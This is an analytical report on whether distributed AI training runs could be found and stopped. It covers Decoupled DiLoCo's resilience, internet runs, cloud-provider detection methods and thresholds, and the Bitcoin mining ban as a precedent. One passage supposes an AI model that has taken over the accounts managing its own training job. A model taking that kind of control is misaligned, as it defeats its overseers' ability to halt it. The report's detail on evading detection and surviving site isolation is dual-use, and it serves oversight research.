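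After a short interruption, a learner resumes from its slightly outdated parameters, and the next 24 fragments bring it up to date. After a long one, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy learner, which keeps training in the meantime. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, had to pause the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a node joined.

### Simulated failures

To test the method, the researchers trained real models while simulating hardware failures from prewritten scripts. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a run with 1.2 million chips would suffer a failure every 26 seconds. This assumed rate is higher than the one Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1 405B, which was about one failure per chip every six years.

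The main measure was goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. The simulator gives these figures:

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
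| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

When chips fail, an elastic run continues on the remaining chips instead of waiting for repairs, but every chip has to stop for tens of seconds while the software rearranges the job. With eight learners, only an eighth of the chips stop. As a rule of thumb, the researchers say that a run with M learners has about the same goodput as an ordinary elastic run with M times fewer chips. The table's results fit this rule, with eight learners on 1.2 million chips and one learner on 150,000 chips both reaching 88%.

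*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares 88% with 27%. Comparing 88% with 58% is fairer, since Google already uses elastic training.

The failures did not visibly harm the models. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, with eight learners and the failure rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. The model averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks and 58.6% on seven vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for a data-parallel model trained without failures. The result was similar for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks and so uses only some of its parameters (here 2.8 billion) at a time.

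Without failures, dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well on text as models trained with data parallelism, but all three scored between 0.8 and 2.1 points lower on vision. These results are slightly weaker than the paper's claim that the method matches data parallelism at every size.

The main weakness of these tests for emergency planning is that the script always restored the failed chips. Whole learners dropped out, but they all rejoined.

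### Learners that come and go

Another experiment comes closer to partial isolation. It tested whether a run could use idle chips at night and return them in the morning. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent learners and added others for part of the time. In the most extreme version, the number of learners rose to 16 and fell back to 4, so the run regularly lost three quarters of its learners. Compared with a run that used the same total compute and four learners throughout, the final loss was 0.23% higher, the benchmark averages differed by 0.1 points, and training took 38% less time.

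INTELLECT-1 became unstable when a third of its nodes dropped out without warning. Google's learners left on a schedule, so the two results don't conflict, but Google's experiment suggests that a sudden drop in the number of learners doesn't in itself damage the model.

The researchers also combined two generations of Google's TPU chips in one run, with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of random variation. The results for a 2-billion-parameter model show why the grace window is needed:

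| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the syncer usually merged a single learner at a time, and the model suffered badly.

### Four American regions

The only real test over long distances used a 12-billion-parameter model and eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. According to Douillard, the links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can often supply. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo for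 Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody would plan such a run without faster links.

The team reports only the speed of this run and did not test switching off a region. If the learners were of equal size, losing the West would have removed three eighths of the computing power, and the experiments with failures and borrowed chips suggest that the other five learners would have kept training.

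In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps, data parallelism needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second with 16-bit values and 0.84 with 4-bit values. In training tests, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B trained successfully with 2-bit values, probably thanks to error feedback.

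### Core Automation: two clusters 9,000 miles apart

The company Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters some 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart. The clusters used different hardware and had a 25-gigabit-per-second link between them. At that distance, they were almost certainly in different countries.

A rough calculation shows what the link allowed. At 16 bits per value, the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 512 gigabits, which would need about 20 seconds to cross:

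32 billion × 16 bits ÷ 25 gigabits per second ≈ 20 seconds

Exchanging gradients after every batch would therefore have left the chips idle most of the time, unless each batch took minutes. With Google's settings (4-bit values and a 24th of the model at each step), the transfer would take 0.2 seconds. Distance matters much less, because light in a fiber covers 14,500 kilometers in about 0.07 seconds, and a method that synchronizes rarely can easily hide that delay.

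Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train over slow links than their computing requirements suggest. Each token passes through only part of the model, so steps are short, but the sites must eventually synchronize all the parameters.

Whether a host could have stopped the run by isolating one cluster depends on how the company divided the model. If each cluster held a complete copy, the other could have continued training with its share of the chips. If some layers or experts existed at only one site, losing either site would have stopped the run until the company moved the missing part. The model's size, the distance between the clusters and the speed of the link aren't enough to determine which arrangement the company used. In either case, a government that could physically reach only one cluster might still have had legal authority over the company that controlled both.

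### Cutting off a site or ordering the owner to stop

With a quorum of one, Decoupled DiLoCo can in principle keep training as long as one learner remains. Isolating seven of eight equal learners would slow the run to about an eighth of its speed and probably lower the model's quality.

The effect of isolating a learner depends on which connections the provider cuts. A learner never waits for the syncer, so if it lost only its outside connection, it would keep training its own full copy of the model for as long as it had data. Under the published algorithm, it wouldn't stop at the planned end of the run, because it gets the overall step count from the syncer. If the provider also cut the connections between the learner's machines, training would halt, because the replicas inside a learner exchange gradients after every batch.

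The syncer is a better target. Google's design assumes that it stays up. The syncer has one part for each learner, and when a learner fails, its part keeps running and gives that learner a weight of zero. The failure tests did not cover isolating a building that contained both a learner and part of the syncer, and doing so might force the team to restart from a checkpoint. Isolating the entire syncer would leave the learners training separately, and their copies of the model would diverge.

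None of this would be necessary if the owner cooperated. Google's Pathways software allocates the chips and coordinates all the learners, so the company could presumably end the job centrally. It would also know where every learner was, whereas nobody had a list of physical locations for Covenant-72B. The syncer logs which learners contributed to each update and when each one failed or returned, which would help an inspector check that no site had been left out.

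Other companies might have to involve outside hosts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger partners to build their data centers. *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, reports that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, and that Microsoft wants to let customers use several of its cloud regions as a single AI supercomputer. If different companies owned the sites, each company could isolate only its own site, but all would have the same customer.

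An order to stop works only while the company still controls its own systems. If a model had taken over the accounts used to manage the job, staff at each site would have to cut off the learners one by one, and they would have to reach every learner because each holds a full copy of the model.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

The largest distributed training run worked out in public detail is a hypothetical one, which Epoch AI designed to test whether local power shortages would hold back AI training. American utilities struggle to supply 5 gigawatts at a single site, let alone 10. But many gas plants run only at peak demand, and Epoch AI picked 23 between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia with 300 to 800 megawatts each to spare.

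Data centers beside those plants could hold about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days, they could carry out a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as large as the run for Grok 4, which Epoch AI regarded as the largest so far. The example model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, it needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

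The design uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites have to exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for this, to keep the delay below about 5%. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The rest of the time goes on the gradient itself:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 million gigabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The total comes to about 0.22 seconds. The fiber and switches would cost $410 million.

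As designed, this run would be easy to interrupt. Every site has to contribute to every batch, so isolating the smallest site, which has about 3% of the power, would stall the other 22 until the operator removed it from the ring. The run would also be impossible to hide, because each site would use hundreds of megawatts and the private cable would cross several states.

Decoupled DiLoCo would change both the resilience and the geography. With 4-bit values and each fragment synchronized every 24 steps, the traffic formula for DiLoCo gives:

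72 trillion × 4 bits ÷ (24 × 4.8 seconds) ≈ 2,500 gigabits per second

That is 1/2,400 of the bandwidth of the links in Epoch AI's design. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200,000 gigabits per second, so the sites would no longer need to be in one country or have their own fiber. But the model would be 6,000 times larger than the one Google trained across four regions, and nobody knows whether the method works as well at that size.

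Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure and require permits from many authorities, and a future training method might need more communication than the links could carry. Developers have tried shorter distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

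### How far internet runs are behind

A single company can apply these methods to as many chips as it owns. Networks of independent contributors first have to attract the chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs of any kind. The biggest had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B, which finished later, falls just below that:

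| Run | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/16,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| Marin 535B (one operator, 2026) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1/190 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design | 5 × 10^28 | 100 |

Google's 5-billion-parameter model, the largest it trained under simulated failures, used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, as little as Pluralis-8B.

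Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford University. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the run, a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters, and expected the main training to end on December 1, 2026. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing. According to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the run needed only 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each with 72 chips, for about three months. So a single donation of time on 792 chips was enough for more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B.

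The comparison also suggests that internet runs are small because they have few chips. Covenant-72B used the work of about 17 participants at a time, or some 135 chips of the same generation if each participant had eight, for about 91 days. Marin has six times as many chips and planned to do 5.6 times as much computing in about the same period. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but Covenant-72B's slow links don't seem to have wasted much of its chips' time. This fits Epoch AI's view that gathering enough compute will limit internet training more than bandwidth will.

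Epoch AI may have overestimated how much compute Covenant AI's network had gathered. It put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a leading data center's. But dividing Covenant-72B's total training compute by 91 days gives only 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, about 5,000 times less than the data center's.

### Whether the gap will close

Internet training runs started from almost nothing. Epoch AI calculates that the largest grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall grew 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's figure is five and a half. The forecast is very sensitive to the growth rate. If internet runs grew 10-fold a year instead, closing the gap would take ten years.

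Internet training runs don't seem to have grown as fast in 2026. With 20-fold growth from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, an internet run would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that, and Pluralis-8B used much less. Teutonic's next model, with 110 billion parameters, would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if it were trained on as much text per parameter as Covenant-72B. If the largest training runs overall have grown another 5-fold since Epoch AI's comparison, they now use about 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

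The amount of hardware a decentralized network can attract may also be limited. Epoch AI considers two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines behind the Bitcoin network are worth around $30 billion, which would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. At its own figure of 20-fold growth a year, however, an increase of that size would take only one to three years.

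Epoch AI thinks training runs over the internet are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade, but they could matter for regulation well before then. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak could pass the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk in about 50 days. Better algorithms and chips also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. A frontier run that had to be stopped in the next few years would very probably belong to a company that a government could name. A smaller run might have no such owner and could still produce a model as capable as the leading models of a few years earlier.

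## Could a cloud provider recognize its share of a run?

When a run has no owner whom a government could order to stop, the companies hosting its machines have to find it before they can isolate anything. Each company would start from its own records. Heim and colleagues sorted these records into five groups, based on published privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers:

| Records | Examples | Do providers already collect them? |
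|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to maintain the service |
| Server measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No |

Providers look at the work itself only with the customer's permission, to keep their machines working, or when the law compels them. Otherwise, they would have to recognize a training run from the other four kinds of record.

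### How much a customer could have computed

Billing records are enough to set an upper limit on the size of a customer's job:

largest possible job = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time rented

A typical participant in Covenant-72B used eight B200 chips. Rahman's hardware figures imply a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for a chip of that generation. Over the run's 91 days or so, the limit is:

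8 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing the run's total compute by its average of 16.9 contributors gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP each, about a fifth of the limit. A host that also measured how busy the chips were could have come closer to the true figure.

If one host holds the whole run, the number of chips a customer used and for how long limits how large the run could have been. For example, a customer with eight chips for three months can't have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But if the run is split across several hosts, a provider could correctly report that a customer was far below every legal threshold while that customer was helping to train a much larger model.

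Providers measure how much data enters and leaves their clusters, and some charge for it. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount, timing and destination of this traffic can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run. But many customers move a lot of data for other reasons, so the traffic is weak evidence unless the provider knows that the customer is training a model.

### Telling training from other work

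Software can often make that distinction without seeing any code. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers had mostly produced the test data themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

More recent classifiers do better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work.

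Those error rates would still produce many false alarms at a large provider. Suppose it hosts 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are training. The classifier would flag 198 of the training jobs and about 300 of the other 9,800, so 60% of its alarms would be false. These error rates are for 30-second recordings. Longer recordings should remove some of the mistakes, though perhaps not for jobs that consistently resemble training.

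A customer who rents a bare machine supplies all its software, so the host may not be able to read or trust the chip's own counters. Power is easier to measure independently. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training from both inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The optimizer's parameter updates were especially recognizable.

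This seems to contradict *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which says that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. The equipment may explain the difference. Gargiulo and Kulp attached a probe that took 10 million readings per second, while an ordinary data center meter is far slower and measures many machines together.

A slower meter can still be useful when there are fewer kinds of workload to tell apart. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm that training steps produce in a whole facility's power use. In simulations with a meter that took two readings per second, they caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, they only had to distinguish training from inference, which the operator had declared as its workload.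 A single eight-chip server would also add very little to a large data center's total power use.

None of these classifiers needs data from the whole run. Between synchronizations, each participant in INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B trained its own replica as usual, so its chips' activity should have looked much like that of any other customer training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classification becomes less accurate when a job is spread across providers. This is probably a bigger problem for methods that rely on the size of the job or the traffic inside a large cluster than for those that examine one chip at a time. But Rahman and Tajdari's results don't settle the question, because they tested nothing larger than a single server with eight chips.

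INTELLECT-2 would have been harder to recognize. Its outside machines only generated attempts at problems, so a classifier would have correctly labeled their work as inference.

### The Seferis and Fist proposal

A provider that knows a customer is training a model may still not know the size of the whole job if the customer has only part of it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to add the parts together. Compute structuring means splitting a training job so that no part is large enough to trigger oversight. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large payment into amounts too small for the bank to report.

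The proposal rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. These providers can record the main measurements of every job without reading the customer's data.
3. They verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs and the customers behind them to one another or to a central body, possibly under code numbers instead of names.
5. Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. If detection forces them to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the rest of the field will have moved on.

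Providers already do most of what the second and third assumptions require. The fourth assumption is the weakest, because Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the reporting it requires exists only in part and that the main obstacles are political and legal.

The method has two stages. In the first, each provider sorts its jobs into three classes. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts the declaration. Otherwise, it compares three measurements with fixed thresholds: the job's total compute, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds is "training", one that reaches only one or two is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training". Seferis and Fist make the "potentially training" class broad because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They also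 argue that a customer who disguises a job can add activity to it but can't reduce the compute the training needs.

In the second stage, an algorithm combines the jobs:

1. It takes one customer's flagged jobs and considers every period in which they were running.
2. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
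4. It repeats the sum for combinations of the two.
5. If any total reaches the legal compute threshold, or if the combined jobs run fast enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, it marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A customer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider, then moves the checkpoint to another provider and uses 6 × 10^25 more. Neither job reaches the threshold, but they total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the algorithm flags the customer. This works only if both providers report to the same place and can tell that they have the same customer.

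The first stage needs a much lower threshold than the second, or it would discard the pieces before anyone could add them up. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that a US executive order used until January 2025. At that threshold, the first stage would catch every piece of a 10^26 FLOP run split into 100 equal parts.

As written, the second stage examines every possible subset of a customer's jobs. That is manageable for 20 jobs, which have about a million subsets, but not for 70, which have about 10^21. A practical version could follow the traffic from one job to the next and add up the jobs it connects.

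### Trying the method on Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was far smaller than the runs the proposal is meant to catch. It is still a useful test, because its participants trained one model together on separately hosted machines. Seferis and Fist give an example figure only for the total-compute threshold, but their instructions are specific enough to estimate the others:

| Measurement | Example threshold | One Covenant-72B participant |
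|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Speed | About 10^18 FLOP per second | 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Bandwidth between the job's servers | That of the best chip-to-chip links | None, if the participant had only one server |
| Data exchanged with another job | About 315 terabytes | About 25 terabytes |

The speed threshold is the rate at which a run of 10^26 FLOP would take three years. For the last row, Seferis and Fist recommend multiplying the size of a frontier model by its number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion two-byte parameters and had about 235,000 updates, which gives 315,000 terabytes, or 315 terabytes after a thousandfold reduction.

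A participant that didn't declare its work would therefore have fallen below all four thresholds, and the first stage would have labeled its job "non-training". Even the whole run used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the compute threshold for a single job. If that threshold were based on the EU's level of 10^25 FLOP, with the same hundredfold margin, it would drop to 10^23. The whole run would then have exceeded it, but each participant would still have been well below it.

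The data threshold depends on an argument about how far developers can reduce communication. Seferis and Fist knew of methods that had reduced it 500-fold, in tests with four servers and models of up to 1 billion parameters. They argue that even with a reduction of 1,000-fold or more, the traffic of a frontier run would still be "very large and detectable". Covenant-72B went further. Its participants compressed each update 146-fold and sent one only every 30 steps:

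146 × 30 ≈ 4,400

Each participant uploaded about 4,400 times less than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient after every step, and about 2,200 times less than with 16-bit gradients. Over the whole run, a participant would have uploaded about 12 terabytes, which would not stand out at a cloud company. Neither would the uploads in two other runs. A node in INTELLECT-1 sent about 17 terabytes in 42 days, and a typical outside machine in Pluralis-8B would have sent about 8 terabytes if it had stayed for all 40 days.

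Downloads fell much less, because each participant fetched the updates of about 16 others. Each participant's downloads were only about 270 times smaller than a full gradient per step, and came to nearly 200 terabytes over the run, an average of about 200 Mbps. A host would have been more likely to notice the downloads than the uploads, although many ordinary customers also fetch large amounts of data from storage.

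Lowering the data threshold to 3 terabytes would catch all three runs, but 3 terabytes over three months averages only about 3 Mbps. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because very few customers can afford to train a frontier model. A threshold this low would apply to far more customers, and inspecting them all would be expensive.

The greater difficulty is that the participants were separate customers. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant IDs, but the algorithm's second stage adds up each customer's jobs separately. Even with perfect reporting from every host, it would have treated the run as dozens of small, unrelated accounts. A regulator could instead group jobs that exchange data with each other, even if they belong to different customers. That might have worked for INTELLECT-1, but Covenant-72B's hosts would have seen traffic only to Cloudflare's storage service, which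 has many other customers.

Cloudflare was in a much better position to recognize the run. It held the participants' storage accounts and could have seen that the same small group downloaded one another's files every 21 minutes. But it supplied none of the AI chips, and the proposal asks for reports only from companies that supply them. The method could naturally be extended to storage services.

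Much of the proposal would have worked for Covenant-72B. The hosts had the records it requires, and a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could probably have recognized the training on each server. Seferis and Fist also expect synchronization at regular intervals, as happened in that run. They suggest treating any job as suspicious if it both looks like training and exchanges data with the outside, and this rule would have flagged every participant. The method fails where it relies on size or a common owner to identify related jobs.

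### Frontier jobs on a few large clouds

The method looks much stronger in the case it was designed for. Suppose a developer splits a 10^26 FLOP run equally among ten cloud companies and trains for 100 days. Each company hosts 10^25 FLOP, ten times the first-stage threshold. At 34% utilization, a figure Heim and colleagues use, each share would take about 3,400 H100 chips. Each share would also narrowly exceed the speed threshold, and its servers would need fast links to one another, so the first stage would label it "training".

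The parts would also be easier to connect. If the model had 405 billion parameters and the developer compressed updates as Covenant-72B did, each site would send about 11 gigabytes per synchronization and receive about 100. That isn't much for a large data center, but a provider has few customers with thousands of chips, so it could examine each one's outside traffic. Heim and colleagues add that if regulators set a threshold just above the size of existing models, anyone splitting up a much larger next-generation run would need more than ten providers with enough capacity. Finding that many without attracting attention would be difficult.

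Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if frontier models could be trained with almost no communication between the parts. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are trained independently and combined only at the end. Researchers had tried this on models much smaller than frontier models. Detection would be even harder if a developer could use a hundred small jobs instead of ten large ones. In that case, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips that can prove what they have been computing.

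Covenant-72B is only partly an example of this. Each participant had a small share of the run, but they exchanged gigabytes every 20 minutes, so they were far from independent. The run was also far smaller than a frontier run, and using many replicas usually takes extra compute, so it doesn't show that a frontier developer could divide a run into such small shares.

Kryś and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the proposal, are less optimistic. They agree that a provider might detect a split run from the volume of data and the internet addresses its machines contact. But they expect this to be "challenging without information sharing between various cloud providers", and in 2025 they judged progress on customer checks and monitoring too slow. They also doubt that the regular traffic pattern is a reliable sign, since INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized only every 38 minutes and the timing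 could vary.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Seferis and Fist assume that providers share information, and Kryś and colleagues point out that they mostly don't. In 2024, Heim and colleagues had already proposed a secure system for exchanging this information, but warned that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them could raise antitrust problems. Rahman and Tajdari add that the method also depends on each host being able to classify the work on its own chips. A single provider could carry out the first stage now, but it could complete the second only for a customer whose jobs were all in its own data centers.

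### From some training to one particular run

In an emergency, a provider would probably be looking for one run that somebody had already named. A list of every customer who is training a model would be of limited use, because training is common and lawful, and isolating all of those customers would interrupt much legitimate work. The provider would need evidence connecting a particular server to the run, and most of that evidence would come from outside its own records.

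If a run's code were public, a provider could use it to work out what to look for. Anyone who knew Covenant-72B's settings could calculate how often each participant would upload and how much data. A provider could also run the software on a spare server, record the server's power use and traffic, and look for customers with matching records. Heim and colleagues recommend collecting similar reference recordings for training jobs in general.

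Timing could narrow the search further. All of Covenant-72B's participants followed a common clock and exchanged data during the same 70 seconds of each 1,270-second round. An unrelated server that sent one burst per round at a random moment would fall within that period 5.5% of the time. The chance of its doing so five times in a row is:

0.055^5 ≈ 1 in 2 million

Five rounds take less than two hours. A provider that checked 10,000 servers would therefore expect almost no accidental matches, although a customer whose software happened to follow the same schedule could still mislead it. This is much easier than searching for unknown runs, because the provider knows exactly what to look for and when.

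A list of participants would be better still. The blockchain listed Covenant-72B's storage accounts. With legal authority, an investigator could have asked Cloudflare which internet addresses uploaded to those accounts, then asked the companies that owned the addresses which customers were using them. Pluralis could have produced a list directly from its admission server. For INTELLECT-1, the list would have come from the central database that tracked the nodes.

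Without public information, a tip-off may be the best way to find a hidden run. Rahman rates whistleblower programs and chip registries as highly effective against companies and other private groups that try to hide a distributed run, and monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective. A run spread over hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman also expects that inspecting even one site could expose the others. The low rating for monitoring applies to internet providers, which see only the connection, while a cloud host also knows which chips the customer rents and how much power they use.

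The host could confirm a match by examining the server's files, if a court or regulator compelled it to. The software and its settings would normally identify the run. But some modern chips can encrypt a customer's work so that even the host can't read it. The same technology could let customers prove what they are running without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested it for this purpose. It would also depend on the customer's cooperation.

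## Acting across borders: China's mining ban and proposals for joint action

Even if every host in one country found and isolated its share of an AI training run, the machines abroad might continue training. No government is known to have cut off its country's share of a run, but in June 2021 China shut down its share of another worldwide computing network by banning Bitcoin mining. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the results.

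### What the ban removed

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers. A miner who guesses correctly adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns newly issued coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses the whole network makes per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. Most miners work through pools, which combine their guesses and divide the earnings. Four pools shared data on their miners' locations with Cambridge.

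China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling for some time. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts it at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. Both figures are estimates based on four mining pools that covered only about 37% of the network. *The Great Mining Migration*, a blog post that uses later Cambridge data, gives 44% (70.9 EH/s) for May 2021.

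The network's total hashrate then fell by 38% in June. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes that this roughly matches China's share, so Chinese miners seem to have stopped at about the same time. The lowest daily figure was 57.47 EH/s on June 27. By December 21, just under six months later, the hashrate had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In February 2022, it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

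Cambridge's figures for individual countries also give monthly totals. The table shows them in EH/s, rounded:

| Month | Whole network | Reported from China | Reported from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | 71 | 90 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30 | 106 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 |

Bitcoin's payment rules help explain the recovery. Over time, the network issues about the same number of coins however many machines take part, so when the Chinese machines stopped, miners elsewhere earned more and had a reason to add machines. A training run that paid its participants from a fixed pool could attract replacements in the same way.

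### Where the machines went

Many owners shipped their machines abroad in containers. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) lists the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada as the main locations by August. The American share of mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August and 37.8% the following January. Not all of this growth came from China, since American capacity had already grown by two thirds in the first half of 2021.

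Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2% to 18.1% between April and August. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to suspend work, and the government raised taxes and began cracking down on unregistered miners. By January, the country's share had fallen to 13.2%.

Other machines stayed in China. The pools' data showed no Chinese mining in July and August, then 30.47 EH/s in September, more than two fifths of the level before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found that much hidden space within a month. It thinks many had been mining secretly over the summer through foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be abroad, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese proxies. The table supports this, since the hashrate reported from China rose by 30 EH/s between August and September while the rest of the world's fell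 by about 15 EH/s.

A machine that hides its location behind a proxy still adds to the network's total, so the 38% fall shows that most Chinese machines did stop in June. The ban was very effective for a few weeks, but much less so once owners had time to move their machines or resume in secret.

### Why a training run would respond differently

Bitcoin mining machines barely need to communicate. Each can guess on its own, as long as it receives new blocks and can report a success. The machines share no model, so when the Chinese ones stopped, the others lost nothing they needed to keep mining. Training replicas, however, depend on one another. INTELLECT-1 had to return to a checkpoint after losing a third of its nodes. Isolating a shared service could have completely interrupted several of the other runs, whereas Bitcoin had no comparable weak point for China to attack.

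The hardware is also different. Bitcoin mining machines use chips that can perform only one kind of calculation, so after the ban their owners had to move them, hide them or abandon them. An owner of AI chips who is ordered to stop one training run can rent the same chips to another customer the next day, and so has much less reason to defy the order. Moving AI chips to another country might also require an American export license.

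However, the organizer of a training run might be able to rent chips elsewhere instead of moving any. New machines joining Pluralis-8B usually needed about seven hours to catch up. An organizer with money and access to spare chips might therefore replace lost machines in days, while a run that depended on a few large clusters might not recover at all, so Bitcoin's six months doesn't predict how long either would take.

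### Whose orders reach whom

A government can order companies on its territory to act, and can often order companies based there to act on machines they run abroad. Isolating every node in INTELLECT-1 might have taken the cooperation of five governments. The United States would have had influence over Covenant-72B wherever the chips were, because Cloudflare, an American company, stored every participant's work.

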